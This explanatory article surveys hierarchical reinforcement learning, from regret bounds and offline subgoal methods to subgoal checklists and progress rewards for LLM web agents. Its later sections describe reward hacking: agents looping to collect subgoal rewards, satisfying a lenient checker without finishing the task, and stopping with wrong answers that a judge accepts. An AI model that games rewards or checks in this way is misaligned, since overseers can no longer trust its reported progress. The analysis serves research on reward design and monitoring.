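Theorists usually measure learning speed by *regret*, the total reward that an agent loses while it learns, compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on regret for environments that divide into regions. An agent leaves a region through an *exit state*, which lies just outside it. Two regions are equivalent if their states match one to one, with the same transition probabilities and rewards. Three numbers then matter:

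- M, the number of states in the largest region, including its exits;
- K, the number of different kinds of region;
- |E|, the total number of exit states.

Wen and colleagues expect a large gain when M × K is much smaller than the total number of states |S|, and |E| is also small compared with |S|. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the regret from learning over T episodes of length H is proportional to

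H³ᐟ² × M√K × √(|A|T)

An earlier bound for the same algorithm without the regions has |S| in place of M√K. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. Before each episode, it draws one model at random from this distribution and plans as if that model were true. After the episode, it updates the distribution with what happened.

Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building with repeated kinds of floors and rooms. Suppose there are 100 rooms of 20 squares, each room with four exits, and the rooms come in two kinds. If the state is just the robot's square, |S| is 2,000, M is 24 and K is 2, so M√K is about 34. The bound is then 59 times smaller than the flat one, and because average regret per episode falls as 1/√T, the robot gets the same guarantee in about 3,500 times fewer episodes. If all 100 rooms are different, M√K is 240 and the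 bound is still eight times smaller. This gain comes from knowing that each move leads only to a nearby state. A designer could also build that knowledge into a flat learner.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows from the start where the regions are and which are equivalent. It also compares only upper bounds, so a flat learner might do better than its bound suggests. If the agent's planner falls short of the optimal policy, the bound has a second term that grows in proportion to T, so a small loss in each episode eventually outweighs anything saved during learning.

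Wen and colleagues also calculate how much computation planning requires. The best exit from a room depends on what lies beyond it, so for each kind of room the planner computes one option for each of X *exit profiles*, which are lists of how valuable the exits might be. The computation is proportional to X(KM²|A| + |E|²), compared with |S|²|A| for a flat planner. With four moves and 400 exit states, that is X × 165,000 compared with 16 million, so the hierarchical planner needs less computation if it uses fewer than about 97 profiles for each kind of room. Nearly all of its computation comes from the |E|² term, so it would lose its advantage in an open-plan building where regions have many exits.

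Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, consider an agent that receives a fixed set of working options. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on regret is proportional to

(D√S + C) × √(S × A × n)

Here n is the number of decisions, A is the number of options, and S is the number of states where an option can start or stop. The *diameter* D is the longest average time to get from one of these states to another by the best route, and C depends on what the designer can assume about rewards and durations. Longer options reduce n, but they can increase D if the agent must take a detour to reach some states. S falls only if options can start in few places. The delivery robot's "fetch" can start on any square in room A, so all those squares still count toward S.

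Fruit and Lazaric describe simple cases in which options provably make regret much smaller. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends this work to tasks with a fixed horizon. Its regret bound includes the factor d√O, where d is the expected number of decisions per episode and O is the number of options. If the delivery robot had ten choices instead of six single actions, but made three decisions per episode instead of 17, this factor would fall from about 42 to about 9.5.

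### How much of the gain comes from exploration?

In 2008, Jong, Hester and Stone tested the claimed benefits of options in grid worlds. Klissarov and colleagues cite their work as evidence that badly matched options can slow learning and lead to very poor exploration. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jong and colleagues found that options could improve exploration, but only with special design and a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from experience replay, the reuse of stored experience, and a flat agent that used it did equally well.

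Nachum and colleagues asked the same question about newer methods, including HIRO. They used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, which had to reach a target in two tasks and push a small block to a target in the other two. After ten million training steps, hierarchical agents did well and flat agents had made almost no progress. The researchers then tested possible reasons for this difference separately.

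The first experiments varied two settings in HIRO, both normally ten steps: how many steps the high-level policy treated as one in training, and how long the agent kept each subgoal while collecting experience. Reducing the training setting to one step badly hurt performance on two tasks, but raising it above two or three had no clear benefit. Keeping subgoals longer helped somewhat on three tasks. Even so, an agent that chose a new subgoal at every step often made progress where flat agents had made almost none.

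Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. In each training batch, 70% of the experience was the shadow agent's own and 30% came from HIRO. If subgoals made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO. With three-step returns, it did about as well on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. Three-step returns alone had not helped an ordinary flat agent, so the improvement came from adding HIRO's experience.

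Finally, they built two flat methods that explore much as a hierarchy does. In *Explore & Exploit*, one agent learns to earn reward and another learns to reach randomly chosen positions, and the program switches between them at intervals. *Switching Ensemble* trains five agents to earn reward and picks one at random to act during each interval. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

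A robot exploring at random gets farther if it keeps each direction for longer, because steps in random directions mostly cancel out. After 100 one-metre steps in random directions, it is typically about 10 metres from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it gets about 32 metres away. Applying random forces to the joints of a four-legged robot moves it even less, since it may not walk at all.

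These results are good evidence that the agents didn't need a high-level policy to choose their subgoals, but weaker evidence against subgoals in general, because Explore & Exploit still trains one agent to reach target positions. The researchers also chose floor coordinates as the goals by hand, used only two-level hierarchies with a fixed interval between decisions, and did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another.

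### Is more data enough?

An agent that learns only from recorded data doesn't explore, so better exploration can't explain a hierarchy's advantage there. Zhou and Kao (2025) point out in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* that HIQL, a hierarchical method, still beat flat methods in this setting. One possible reason is that the flat methods needed more data.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and getting a humanoid robot across a giant maze. The researchers made everything else as easy as they could, giving the agents exact positions instead of images and leaving out test goals that differed too much from the training data.

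None of the four standard flat methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving well below 100% as the data grew from a million steps to a billion. The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so how the data was collected was probably not the cause. A network with 591 million parameters, 35 times the normal size, took eight days to train and still didn't master the tasks. Changing the learning rate, batch size and training time didn't solve the problem either.

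To look for the cause, Park and colleagues built a simple task like a combination lock. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained agents on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. One-step learning and 64-step returns fitted their own targets about equally well, but one-step learning gave much less accurate values, especially far from the goal.

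In one-step learning, each target includes the estimated value of the next state, so errors accumulate backward along the chain. If each update adds 0.01 of overestimation, the first state's estimate in a chain of 4,096 steps will be too high by about 41. With 64-step returns, the same chain takes only 64 updates, and the error is 0.64. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to fix this problem.

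Turning values into actions is a separate difficulty for the agent. A flat policy must learn the right first move for every distant goal, which may depend on the layout of the whole maze. A hierarchy splits this task into two simpler problems.

Park and colleagues therefore tested remedies for each problem. Adding n-step returns to a flat method improved results substantially on many tasks. Adding a hierarchical policy to plain imitation, with no reinforcement learning, also helped significantly, but on different tasks. With eight cubes, it was hard to get any successes without a hierarchical policy.

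Their method, SHARSA, combines the two. Its high-level policy learns to propose subgoals that resemble the states recorded agents reached n steps later. When SHARSA acts, this policy proposes several subgoals, a value function trained with n-step returns picks the best one, and a low-level policy imitates the recorded actions that led to such states. Only SHARSA and a variant that also selects among low-level actions achieved nontrivial success on all four tasks.

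More data alone did not fix the flat methods. Two remedies helped, but one of them, n-step returns, needs no subgoals. None of the methods mastered all four tasks, and SHARSA's results did not always improve with more data. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, which would be false if the robot in the log regularly circled a table before going to the door.

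### Subgoals in training only

Zhou and Kao tried to give a flat policy the advantages that HIQL gets from its hierarchy. One is a clearer signal about which action is better, because discounting shrinks a nearby reward much less than a distant one. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1, one step of progress raises the value by about 0.00007 if the goal is 500 steps away, and by about 0.008, or 118 times as much, if the policy is given a subgoal 25 steps away.

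Researchers tested whether HIQL, a hierarchical method, outperforms flat methods because nearby subgoals give a clearer learning signal. They trained a flat policy using estimates of how much each action helped it reach a nearby subgoal. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, this policy succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat method and 90% for HIQL. The clearer signal therefore explained only part of the difference.

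Zhou and Kao also found that training a policy only on nearby goals gives it many more good actions to learn from in recorded data. Suppose a log shows the delivery robot driving down a corridor. Each recorded move is probably a good way to reach the square where the robot was 25 steps later. But it may be a poor way to reach a desk three rooms away, and the log may contain few good examples for that desk.

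Their algorithm, *Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping* (SAW), uses this in three stages:

1. It trains a value function V(s, g), which estimates how close state s is to goal g.
2. It trains a helper policy to reach states that are only a short way ahead in the recordings. The distance k is 25 steps for walking robots and 10 for robot arms.
3. It trains the final, flat policy to reach any goal g. For a recorded state s, it looks up the state w that came k steps later. It then moves the flat policy's choice of action for goal g towards the helper's choice for w.

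In the last stage, some recorded subgoals lead towards g and others lead away from it. SAW therefore gives each one a weight of

exp( β [ V(w, g) − V(s, g) ] )

where β controls how selective the training is. With β = 3, a subgoal that raises the value by 1 gets a weight of about 20, and one that lowers it by 1 gets about 0.05. The flat policy thus learns almost entirely from useful subgoals. SAW also adds a standard term that favours recorded actions with a high estimated value for the final goal. This term matters most in short tasks where the agent has to combine parts of different recordings.

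*Bootstrapping* here means training one policy on the output of another. SAW and an earlier method, reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals, both do this, but the earlier method needed an extra network to generate the subgoals, while SAW takes them directly from the recordings. After training, the designer can discard the helper policy and keep only the policy that receives the state and the final goal.

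Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 sets of recordings and took the results for other methods from the benchmark's original paper. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| Task | HIQL | Best earlier flat method | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 65% | 16% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 49% | 24% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 12% | 3% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and buttons | 38% | 51% | 63% |
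| Robot arm, three cubes | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze, camera images | 53% | 84% | 82% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze, camera images | 6% | 47% | 10% |

SAW matched or beat HIQL on nearly all the tasks, so a deployed agent may not need subgoals even when they were essential to its training. SAW's single policy also avoids a problem HIQL has with large state spaces. HIQL failed when it had to predict subgoals as complete observations, and the compressed subgoals it normally uses limited what its low-level policy could do.

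The exception in the last row contradicts Zhou and Kao's general claim that SAW matches or surpasses the earlier methods. The flat method that did best there learns its values by contrasting states that followed an action with states that didn't. The value functions of both SAW and HIQL became unstable during training on this task. On another task, with a single cube, SAW scored 32% at first and 72% after the researchers changed a setting of its value function.

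It is also unclear how far the result extends to harder tasks. SAW almost always failed with three cubes, as did every other method compared that used exact positions. Park and colleagues found hierarchical policies most useful with eight cubes and far more data, but they did not test SAW. Zhou and Kao expect methods that generate new subgoals to do better when the recordings rarely contain good short routes.

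### Performance, experience and computation

Klissarov and colleagues describe a trade-off among an agent's eventual reward, the experience it needs and the computation it uses. Learning the best flat policy may take too much experience or computation. An agent with a hierarchy often learns a reasonable policy sooner, but its final policy may be worse than the best flat one. Extra computation can sometimes replace experience, for instance if the agent plans with a learned model instead of trying more actions.

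An agent that has to discover its own subgoals also needs experience to find them. Suppose the delivery robot spends 60,000 steps finding useful options, which then reduce the experience it needs for each new task from 5,000 steps to 2,000. At 3,000 steps saved per task, it takes 20 tasks to make up for the 60,000. If the options also send the robot through the north door, adding two steps to each delivery, the extra steps cancel the saving on a task after 1,500 deliveries.

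Designers can rarely make this calculation in advance. Li and colleagues cite this difficulty as one reason skills are not widely used, and note that most of reinforcement learning's major successes did not use them. Their examples include agents that beat human players at every Atari game and the training of language models on human preferences.

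## Can completed subgoals be trusted as a measure of progress?

A supervisor could use the fraction of subgoals an agent has completed as a measure of progress when deciding whether to let it continue, and a designer could use the same fraction as extra reward in training. For monitoring, it is enough that runs with more completed subgoals succeed more often. Rewards are riskier because they change how the agent behaves. A pick-up by the delivery robot is good evidence that a delivery will follow as long as nobody rewards pick-ups. Once every pick-up earns a point, the robot may learn to pick up the same parcel over and over.

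*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Taiyi Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers both uses. The researchers gave one web agent a checklist of subgoals to consult while it worked, and trained another with extra reward for progress through its subgoals. They called the training method MiRA (unrelated to the *MIRA* paper on limited guidance from language models). They ran their tests on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites that include a forum, a map, an online shop and GitLab, a site for storing code.

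### How the subgoals are written and checked

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model, writes the subgoals. It receives the user's request, a screenshot of the first page and a few worked examples, and must produce exactly four subgoals. For a user who wants a sports forum to recommend running shoes for under $100, the subgoals are to go to the forum, start a new post, write a title and text asking for shoes under $100, and submit the post.

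Four steps suit some tasks better than others. Another user wants to like all of one person's posts in a forum. The third subgoal is to like the first post, and the fourth is to repeat this for all other visible posts. If the posts continue on a second page, the agent can complete all four subgoals without finishing the task.

Gemini also checks whether subgoals are complete. After each action, it updates the list of ones and zeros that records the agent's progress, and the program adds this list to the next prompt. The agent can then plan for any open subgoal without going over the whole history again.

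Some of these checks rest on much better evidence than others. In the to-do example from GitLab, the page's URL shows that the agent has reached the to-do page. The third subgoal, reviewing the list, changes nothing on the website, and the model marked it complete because its own reasoning had listed the items. The same model writes the subgoals, acts on them and judges the result, so if it misunderstands the request, it can make the same mistake in all three.

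An early mistake can also make later checks misleading. In a run that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent had to find the Pennsylvania college where the series *The Chair* was filmed and show it on a map, but it opened the page of a 2007 film with the same title. An agent that makes this mistake can still copy a place name, search for it and display it on the map, and a lenient checker would mark those last three subgoals complete.

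### How well do completed subgoals predict success?

Wang and colleagues compared the subgoals completed in each run with the run's final result. They first treated a complete checklist as a prediction of success, which gives two statistics:

- *Precision* is the share of runs with complete checklists that succeeded. It was 0.79.
- *Recall* is the share of successful runs that had complete checklists. It was 0.60.

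These figures would result, for example, from 63 successful runs and 48 complete checklists, with 38 runs in both groups. A supervisor who accepted only runs with complete checklists would accept 10 failures and reject 25 successes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the modest recall to agents that find another valid route and skip a subgoal. Checker errors could produce the same result. If every successful run completed all four subgoals but the checker independently missed each one 12% of the time, recall would also be about 0.60 (0.88⁴).

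The researchers then scored each run by the fraction of subgoals it completed, and used the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC) to measure how well this score separates successful runs from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. It would be 0.5 for a score unrelated to success and 1 for a perfect score. Suppose three successful runs completed 4, 4 and 2 subgoals, and three failed runs completed 3, 1 and 0. The successful run has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

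The fraction of subgoals completed had a measured AUROC of 0.84, so it is a better guide than the strict test of whether the agent completed all of them. The success rate also rose with each additional subgoal completed. *Kendall's τ*, which compares how often two rankings agree and disagree about pairs of runs, was 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because every run either succeeds or fails, many pairs tie on the outcome, and even a score that perfectly separated successes from failures would usually have a τ below 1.

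These results are of limited use for live monitoring because the scores describe whole runs, whereas a supervisor has to decide partway through. An agent that has completed two subgoals after five actions may be on course or about to get stuck, and an AUROC for finished runs doesn't show which. The researchers also revised the examples in Gemini's prompt until the validation results stopped improving, so the figures may be lower on new kinds of task.

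The runs came from an agent trained with MiRA, which had rewarded it for completing subgoals like the ones in the test. This training could have strengthened the link between subgoals and success by teaching the agent to follow the expected route, or weakened it by teaching the agent to satisfy the checker.

*JHiMA-WebRL* (Mondal and Wang, 2026) is a useful comparison because its agent earned a reward only for completing the whole task. Mondal and Wang trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one to write subgoals and the other to act on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex then judged which subgoals the agent had completed. The AUROC was 0.836 before reinforcement learning and 0.838 afterwards, and Kendall's τ rose from 0.503 to 0.516.

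An AUROC of about 0.84 therefore doesn't depend on rewarding subgoals. But Mondal and Wang had already trained the acting model to work from a list of subgoals. Neither study measured how well completed subgoals predict the success of an agent that has never seen such a list.

### Does the checklist help the agent?

When Gemini 2.5 Pro used the checklist, its success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks out of 165. The improvement came mainly from runs that would otherwise have stalled. Without the checklist, Gemini got stuck partway in 48% of its runs, often repeating the same few actions, and the checklist reduced this to 40%. However, the agent also stopped with a wrong answer more often, in 12.0% of runs, up from 9.5%. On GitLab, success rose from 30% to 50%, but on the forum it fell from 31.6% to 26.3%, a difference of one task.

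The benefit depended on how much reasoning the model could do before each action. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent with the checklist succeeded about 24% of the time, hardly more than plain Gemini. With 8,192 tokens it reached about 32.5%, but each step took 19 seconds instead of 6.5. With 16,384 tokens, success fell to about 26%. The 32.1% comes from a setting in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning, at almost 17 seconds per step. Separating the checklist's contribution from that of longer reasoning would require testing the agent with and without the checklist at the same limits.

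### Turning the checklist into a reward

In MiRA, the extra reward comes from a progress score between 0 and 1. The researchers start with a successful run and note when the agent completed each subgoal. If there are K subgoals, and the agent completed number j at step tⱼ and the next one at step tⱼ₊₁, the score at a step t between them is

p = [ j + (t − tⱼ) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) ] / K

Suppose the delivery robot has three subgoals: it picks up the parcel on its 6th action, reaches the south doorway on its 12th and delivers on its 17th. Each subgoal adds one third to the score, however hard it is, and the score rises evenly with each action between subgoals. The score is therefore 1/6 after three actions, 1/3 after six and 1/2 after nine. Wasted moves also count as progress, because they raise the score as much as useful ones on the way to the same subgoal.

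The formula depends on when the next subgoal is completed, so it works only on recorded runs. To get a score during a run, the researchers train a neural network, the *potential critic*, to predict p from the user's request, the agent's past actions and the current page. They train it only on successful runs that have fewer than 15 steps and repeat no action more than five times. The network therefore has few examples of an agent that completes most of its subgoals and then fails. It continues to learn from new runs as the agent trains.

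At each step, the agent receives

r′ = r + α [ P(s′) − P(s) ]

where r is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise, and P(s) and P(s′) are the network's scores before and after the action. The researchers chose α = 0.3. A run that takes the score from 0 to 1 therefore earns 0.3 in total for progress, before discounting.

The study's headline result is that MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma3-12B, an open model from Google, from 6.4% to 43.0%. Much of this rise came before any reinforcement learning:

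| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 6.4% |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement learning methods for agents of this kind. Imitation accounts for 24.5 of the 36.6 points gained in total. MiRA leads WebRL by 7.9 points, or about 13 tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed only the potential critic from MiRA, success levelled off at about 35%, so the progress reward added about eight points.

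Other parts of MiRA mattered as much. When the researchers replaced its rule for updating the agent with a more common one, success reached only about 33%. The progress reward also didn't help everywhere. MiRA raised success over WebRL from 43.3% to 56.7% on GitLab and from 40.0% to 54.3% on the shop's administration pages, but both methods scored 30.8% on the map.

An agent that never completes its first subgoal has only the distant reward to learn from, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Before reinforcement learning, their agent typically completed its first subgoals and then stalled. By the end of training, it completed the subgoals one after another during a run.

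### When is it safe to reward a subgoal?

The simplest method is to give a fixed reward for each completed subgoal. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point whenever it picks up the parcel and 5 for putting it on a desk four steps later, with γ = 0.9. If it picks up the parcel and delivers it, the return from the moment of the pick-up is

1 + 0.9⁴ × 5 ≈ 4.28

The robot could instead drop the parcel and pick it up again every two steps, forever:

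1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

An optimal robot would therefore never deliver the parcel. The designer could raise the delivery reward, but it would have to be more than 6.5 for this desk and more than 13.5 for a desk 11 steps away.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early experiment in which this happened. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

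A designer can stop the loop by rewarding each subgoal only once, but the reward may still change which route is best. In the original two-room building, delivery earns 1 point, and the southern route takes 17 actions while the northern one takes 19. Suppose the robot also earns 0.5 points the first time it carries the parcel into either doorway. It reaches the northern doorway on its 9th action and the southern one on its 12th. After discounting, the northern route is worth 0.150 for delivery plus 0.215 for the bonus, or 0.365, while the southern route is worth 0.185 plus 0.157, or 0.342. The robot therefore takes the slower northern route because it earns the bonus sooner there.

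Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoided both problems with potential-based shaping, the method that Toro Icarte and colleagues later applied to reward machines. If Φ is a state's score, or *potential*, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 1 when the robot holds the parcel and 0 when it doesn't. Picking up the parcel earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and dropping it earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The drop comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.9, and the cycle earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Delivery still earns 5 points, which are worth 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28 when discounted back to the pick-up.

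The same cancellation happens on any route. If a run lasts T steps, its total shaping reward is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every intermediate potential cancels in this way, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All runs from the same starting state have the same Φ(s₀), so if the final term is zero, shaping adds the same constant to every run's return and can't change which policy is best. The action values become Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action doesn't change.

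*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards on individual steps. In the earlier reward-machine example, the robot earned a little for every ordinary move. But because the starting state's potential was −0.9, shaping added 0.9 both to the value of delivering the parcel and to the value of wandering forever.

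The final term can reward the robot for quitting early. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each potential is subtracted on the following step, so the potential of a run's last state is never subtracted. Suppose the robot can end a run at any time, and delivery earns only 1 point. If it picks up the parcel and quits on the next step, it keeps 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, whereas delivering is worth only 0.66. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Quitting then subtracts 1 point, discounted to 0.9, so the robot's total falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

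*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a drawback of this solution. If only the goal earns a reward, every run that ends without reaching it now has the same return, whether the agent nearly succeeded or never moved. An algorithm that compares only the returns of whole runs can't learn from the difference. Shaping can still help an algorithm that learns step by step, because the reward for a pick-up arrives immediately and the correction comes later. The paper's method keeps nonzero potentials at the end of a run, giving up the guarantee to learn faster.

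Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of extra reward could change the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use other rewards safely.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. Suppose the designer bases Φ on straight-line distance to the desk. A robot separated from the desk by a wall will lose reward when it first heads for the door, which is the problem Zhang identified in HIRO. With a potential, this can slow the robot's learning, but the best route still goes through the door.

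A good potential speeds up learning, and the best one is the optimal value of each state. Each correct action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average, and every mistake costs something immediately. Designers don't know these values in advance, but they can estimate them from subgoals. Klassen describes a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, losing a point at each step. Ng and colleagues used

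Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. With t = 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. This is close to what MiRA does when it gives an equal share of progress to each subgoal.

### Why MiRA's reward has no such guarantee

The guarantee fails because of how MiRA uses the score. MiRA's potential comes from a neural network that changes during training, but neither fact rules out the guarantee. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of a run, so the network's use of past actions doesn't rule it out either.

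The first difference is a missing discount. MiRA rewards P(s′) − P(s) but calculates returns with γ = 0.9, so the intermediate scores no longer cancel. The difference can be written as

P(s′) − P(s) = [γP(s′) − P(s)] + (1 − γ)P(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper shaping. The rest is a small reward on every step for being in a state with a high score. If the robot that drops and regrasps its parcel received this kind of reward, with P = 1 when it holds the parcel and 0 otherwise, each pick-up would add 1 and each drop would subtract 1 a step later. After discounting, a cycle would be worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and repeating it forever would still be worth about 0.53, a tenth of what the robot could earn from the fixed reward.

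MiRA also doesn't set the score to zero when a run ends. The training labels set it to 1 at the end of a successful run, and a failed run keeps the score it had.

Together, these differences can make failure more attractive than success. Suppose a web agent has 15 steps and two options. It can complete a subgoal on each of its first three actions and then get stuck with a score of 0.75. With α = 0.3, it earns 0.075 for each subgoal, and the run is worth

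0.075 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.203

The other option skips the checklist and has an 80% chance of completing the task on the 15th step. If the network doesn't score this route as progress, the route earns no extra reward and is worth 0.8 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.183. The agent would therefore choose the first option and get stuck. If MiRA included the missing discount, the first option would be worth only about 0.046. If it also set the final score to zero, the first option would be worth nothing.

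Wang and colleagues argue that the progress reward doesn't bias the agent, because a separate network estimates the chance of success from final results alone. But the agent doesn't learn from that network alone. Part of its update uses

r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the estimated chance of success and r′ includes the progress reward. Suppose V is 0.40. One action completes a subgoal without improving the agent's chances, so it gets 0.075 + 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.035. Another completes no subgoal but raises the chance of success to 0.46, and gets 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.014. This part of the update favours the useless action. With proper shaping, V would have to fall by the potential of each state, which would cancel the progress reward exactly.

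The researchers partly concede the point, writing that signals like theirs "no longer satisfy strict PBRS [potential-based reward shaping] assumptions" and describing their approach as pragmatic. The proof in their appendix covers the standard formula with the discount, not the one they used for training.

One way to recover the guarantee is to reduce the extra reward to zero before training ends. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential-based one in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy, and proposed shrinking the extra reward during training instead. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work, in which the designer gradually removes the subgoals.

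### Completing the checks without doing the task

MiRA's results contain some evidence that agents pursue subgoals at the expense of the task. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied α, the weight of the progress reward:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

At α = 0.8, the agent did worse than with no progress reward at all. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to subgoal progress. Their explanation is plausible, but a large extra reward could also make learning unstable. Counting the runs at each value of α that completed every subgoal and still failed would help distinguish the two explanations.

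Potential-based shaping may be less sensitive to this choice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares it with standard extra rewards for a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly, but changing their size did much less harm. A humanoid robot has little in common with a web agent, so the result doesn't establish that MiRA would improve with potential-based shaping.

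MiRA also changed how the agent failed. After imitation training, Gemma3-12B got stuck in about 33% of its runs. MiRA reduced this to about 21%, but the share of runs that ended with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues consider this a good trade, since the agent now finishes the task. They report that all the trained agents tend to stop too readily, because stopping at the right moment earns a large reward. The language model that judged success in training made this worse, because it often checked that the agent had reached the right page but not that its answer was correct. An agent could therefore earn the full reward for opening the right invoice even if it reported the wrong total. Removing the subgoal rewards wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the check on the objective.

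Similar concerns apply to *process reward models*, which score the steps of a run, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the result. Wang and colleagues describe two recent process reward models for agents. Web-Shepherd (Chae and colleagues, 2025) checks a web agent's progress against a list of subgoals. AgentPRM gives each step one score for how likely the agent is to succeed and another for how much the step has advanced the task. A program can use these scores to abandon unpromising attempts early. According to Wang and colleagues, such models are often slow to run, and agents can learn to exploit their errors.

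The MiRA paper presents explicit subgoals as a more reliable alternative. They are easier to inspect than a bare score, but a language model still decides whether the agent has completed each one, and a neural network then turns those decisions into a score. Errors can enter at both steps. The paper also compares MiRA to a process reward model.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off for agents that operate apps and websites. It concludes that sparse rewards hinder learning and overly dense ones encourage *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. It ranks three ways to calculate rewards. Fixed rules are the most precise but apply to the fewest tasks. Learned rewards give frequent feedback. Language-model judges can handle the widest range of tasks but may report things that didn't happen.

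*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) tries to limit the problem by using fixed rules to decide whether a run has reached each milestone. Its method, ADMIRE, takes milestones from key steps in successful runs and updates them as the agent improves. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a positive reward, so detours earn nothing. A failed run gets partial credit for the milestones it reached. This credit helps an agent that rarely succeeds, but proper shaping would cancel it by the end of the run. No theorem therefore guarantees that ADMIRE avoids reward hacking, and how well it does so depends on its choice of milestones.

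### Subgoals without subgoal rewards

A designer can also use subgoals to guide an agent and reward only the final result, as Mondal and Wang do in JHiMA-WebRL. One model, the decomposer, writes a list of subgoals from the user's request and the first screenshot, and a second model, the actor, follows the list. For each training task, the decomposer writes three lists and the actor makes seven attempts with each. The program gives a reward of 1 for each attempt that completes the task.

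Suppose the actor succeeds in five of seven attempts with the first list and two of seven with each of the other two. The average success rate is 3/7. The first list is 2/7 above average, so the update makes the decomposer more likely to write lists like it, in proportion to that difference. The other two lists are each 1/7 below average and become less likely. The program trains the actor by comparing attempts that used the same list. Neither model is rewarded for completing a subgoal that doesn't help with the task.

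The system succeeded on 37.2% of 154 tasks from a revised version of WebArena-Lite. A single model with 32 billion parameters, which Mondal and Wang trained on the same reinforcement learning tasks, succeeded on 24.0%. But little of this difference comes from subgoals. An actor trained without subgoals reached 34.9% with the same number of attempts per task and 35.2% with a third as many attempts. The two models together reached 35.1% before any reinforcement learning.

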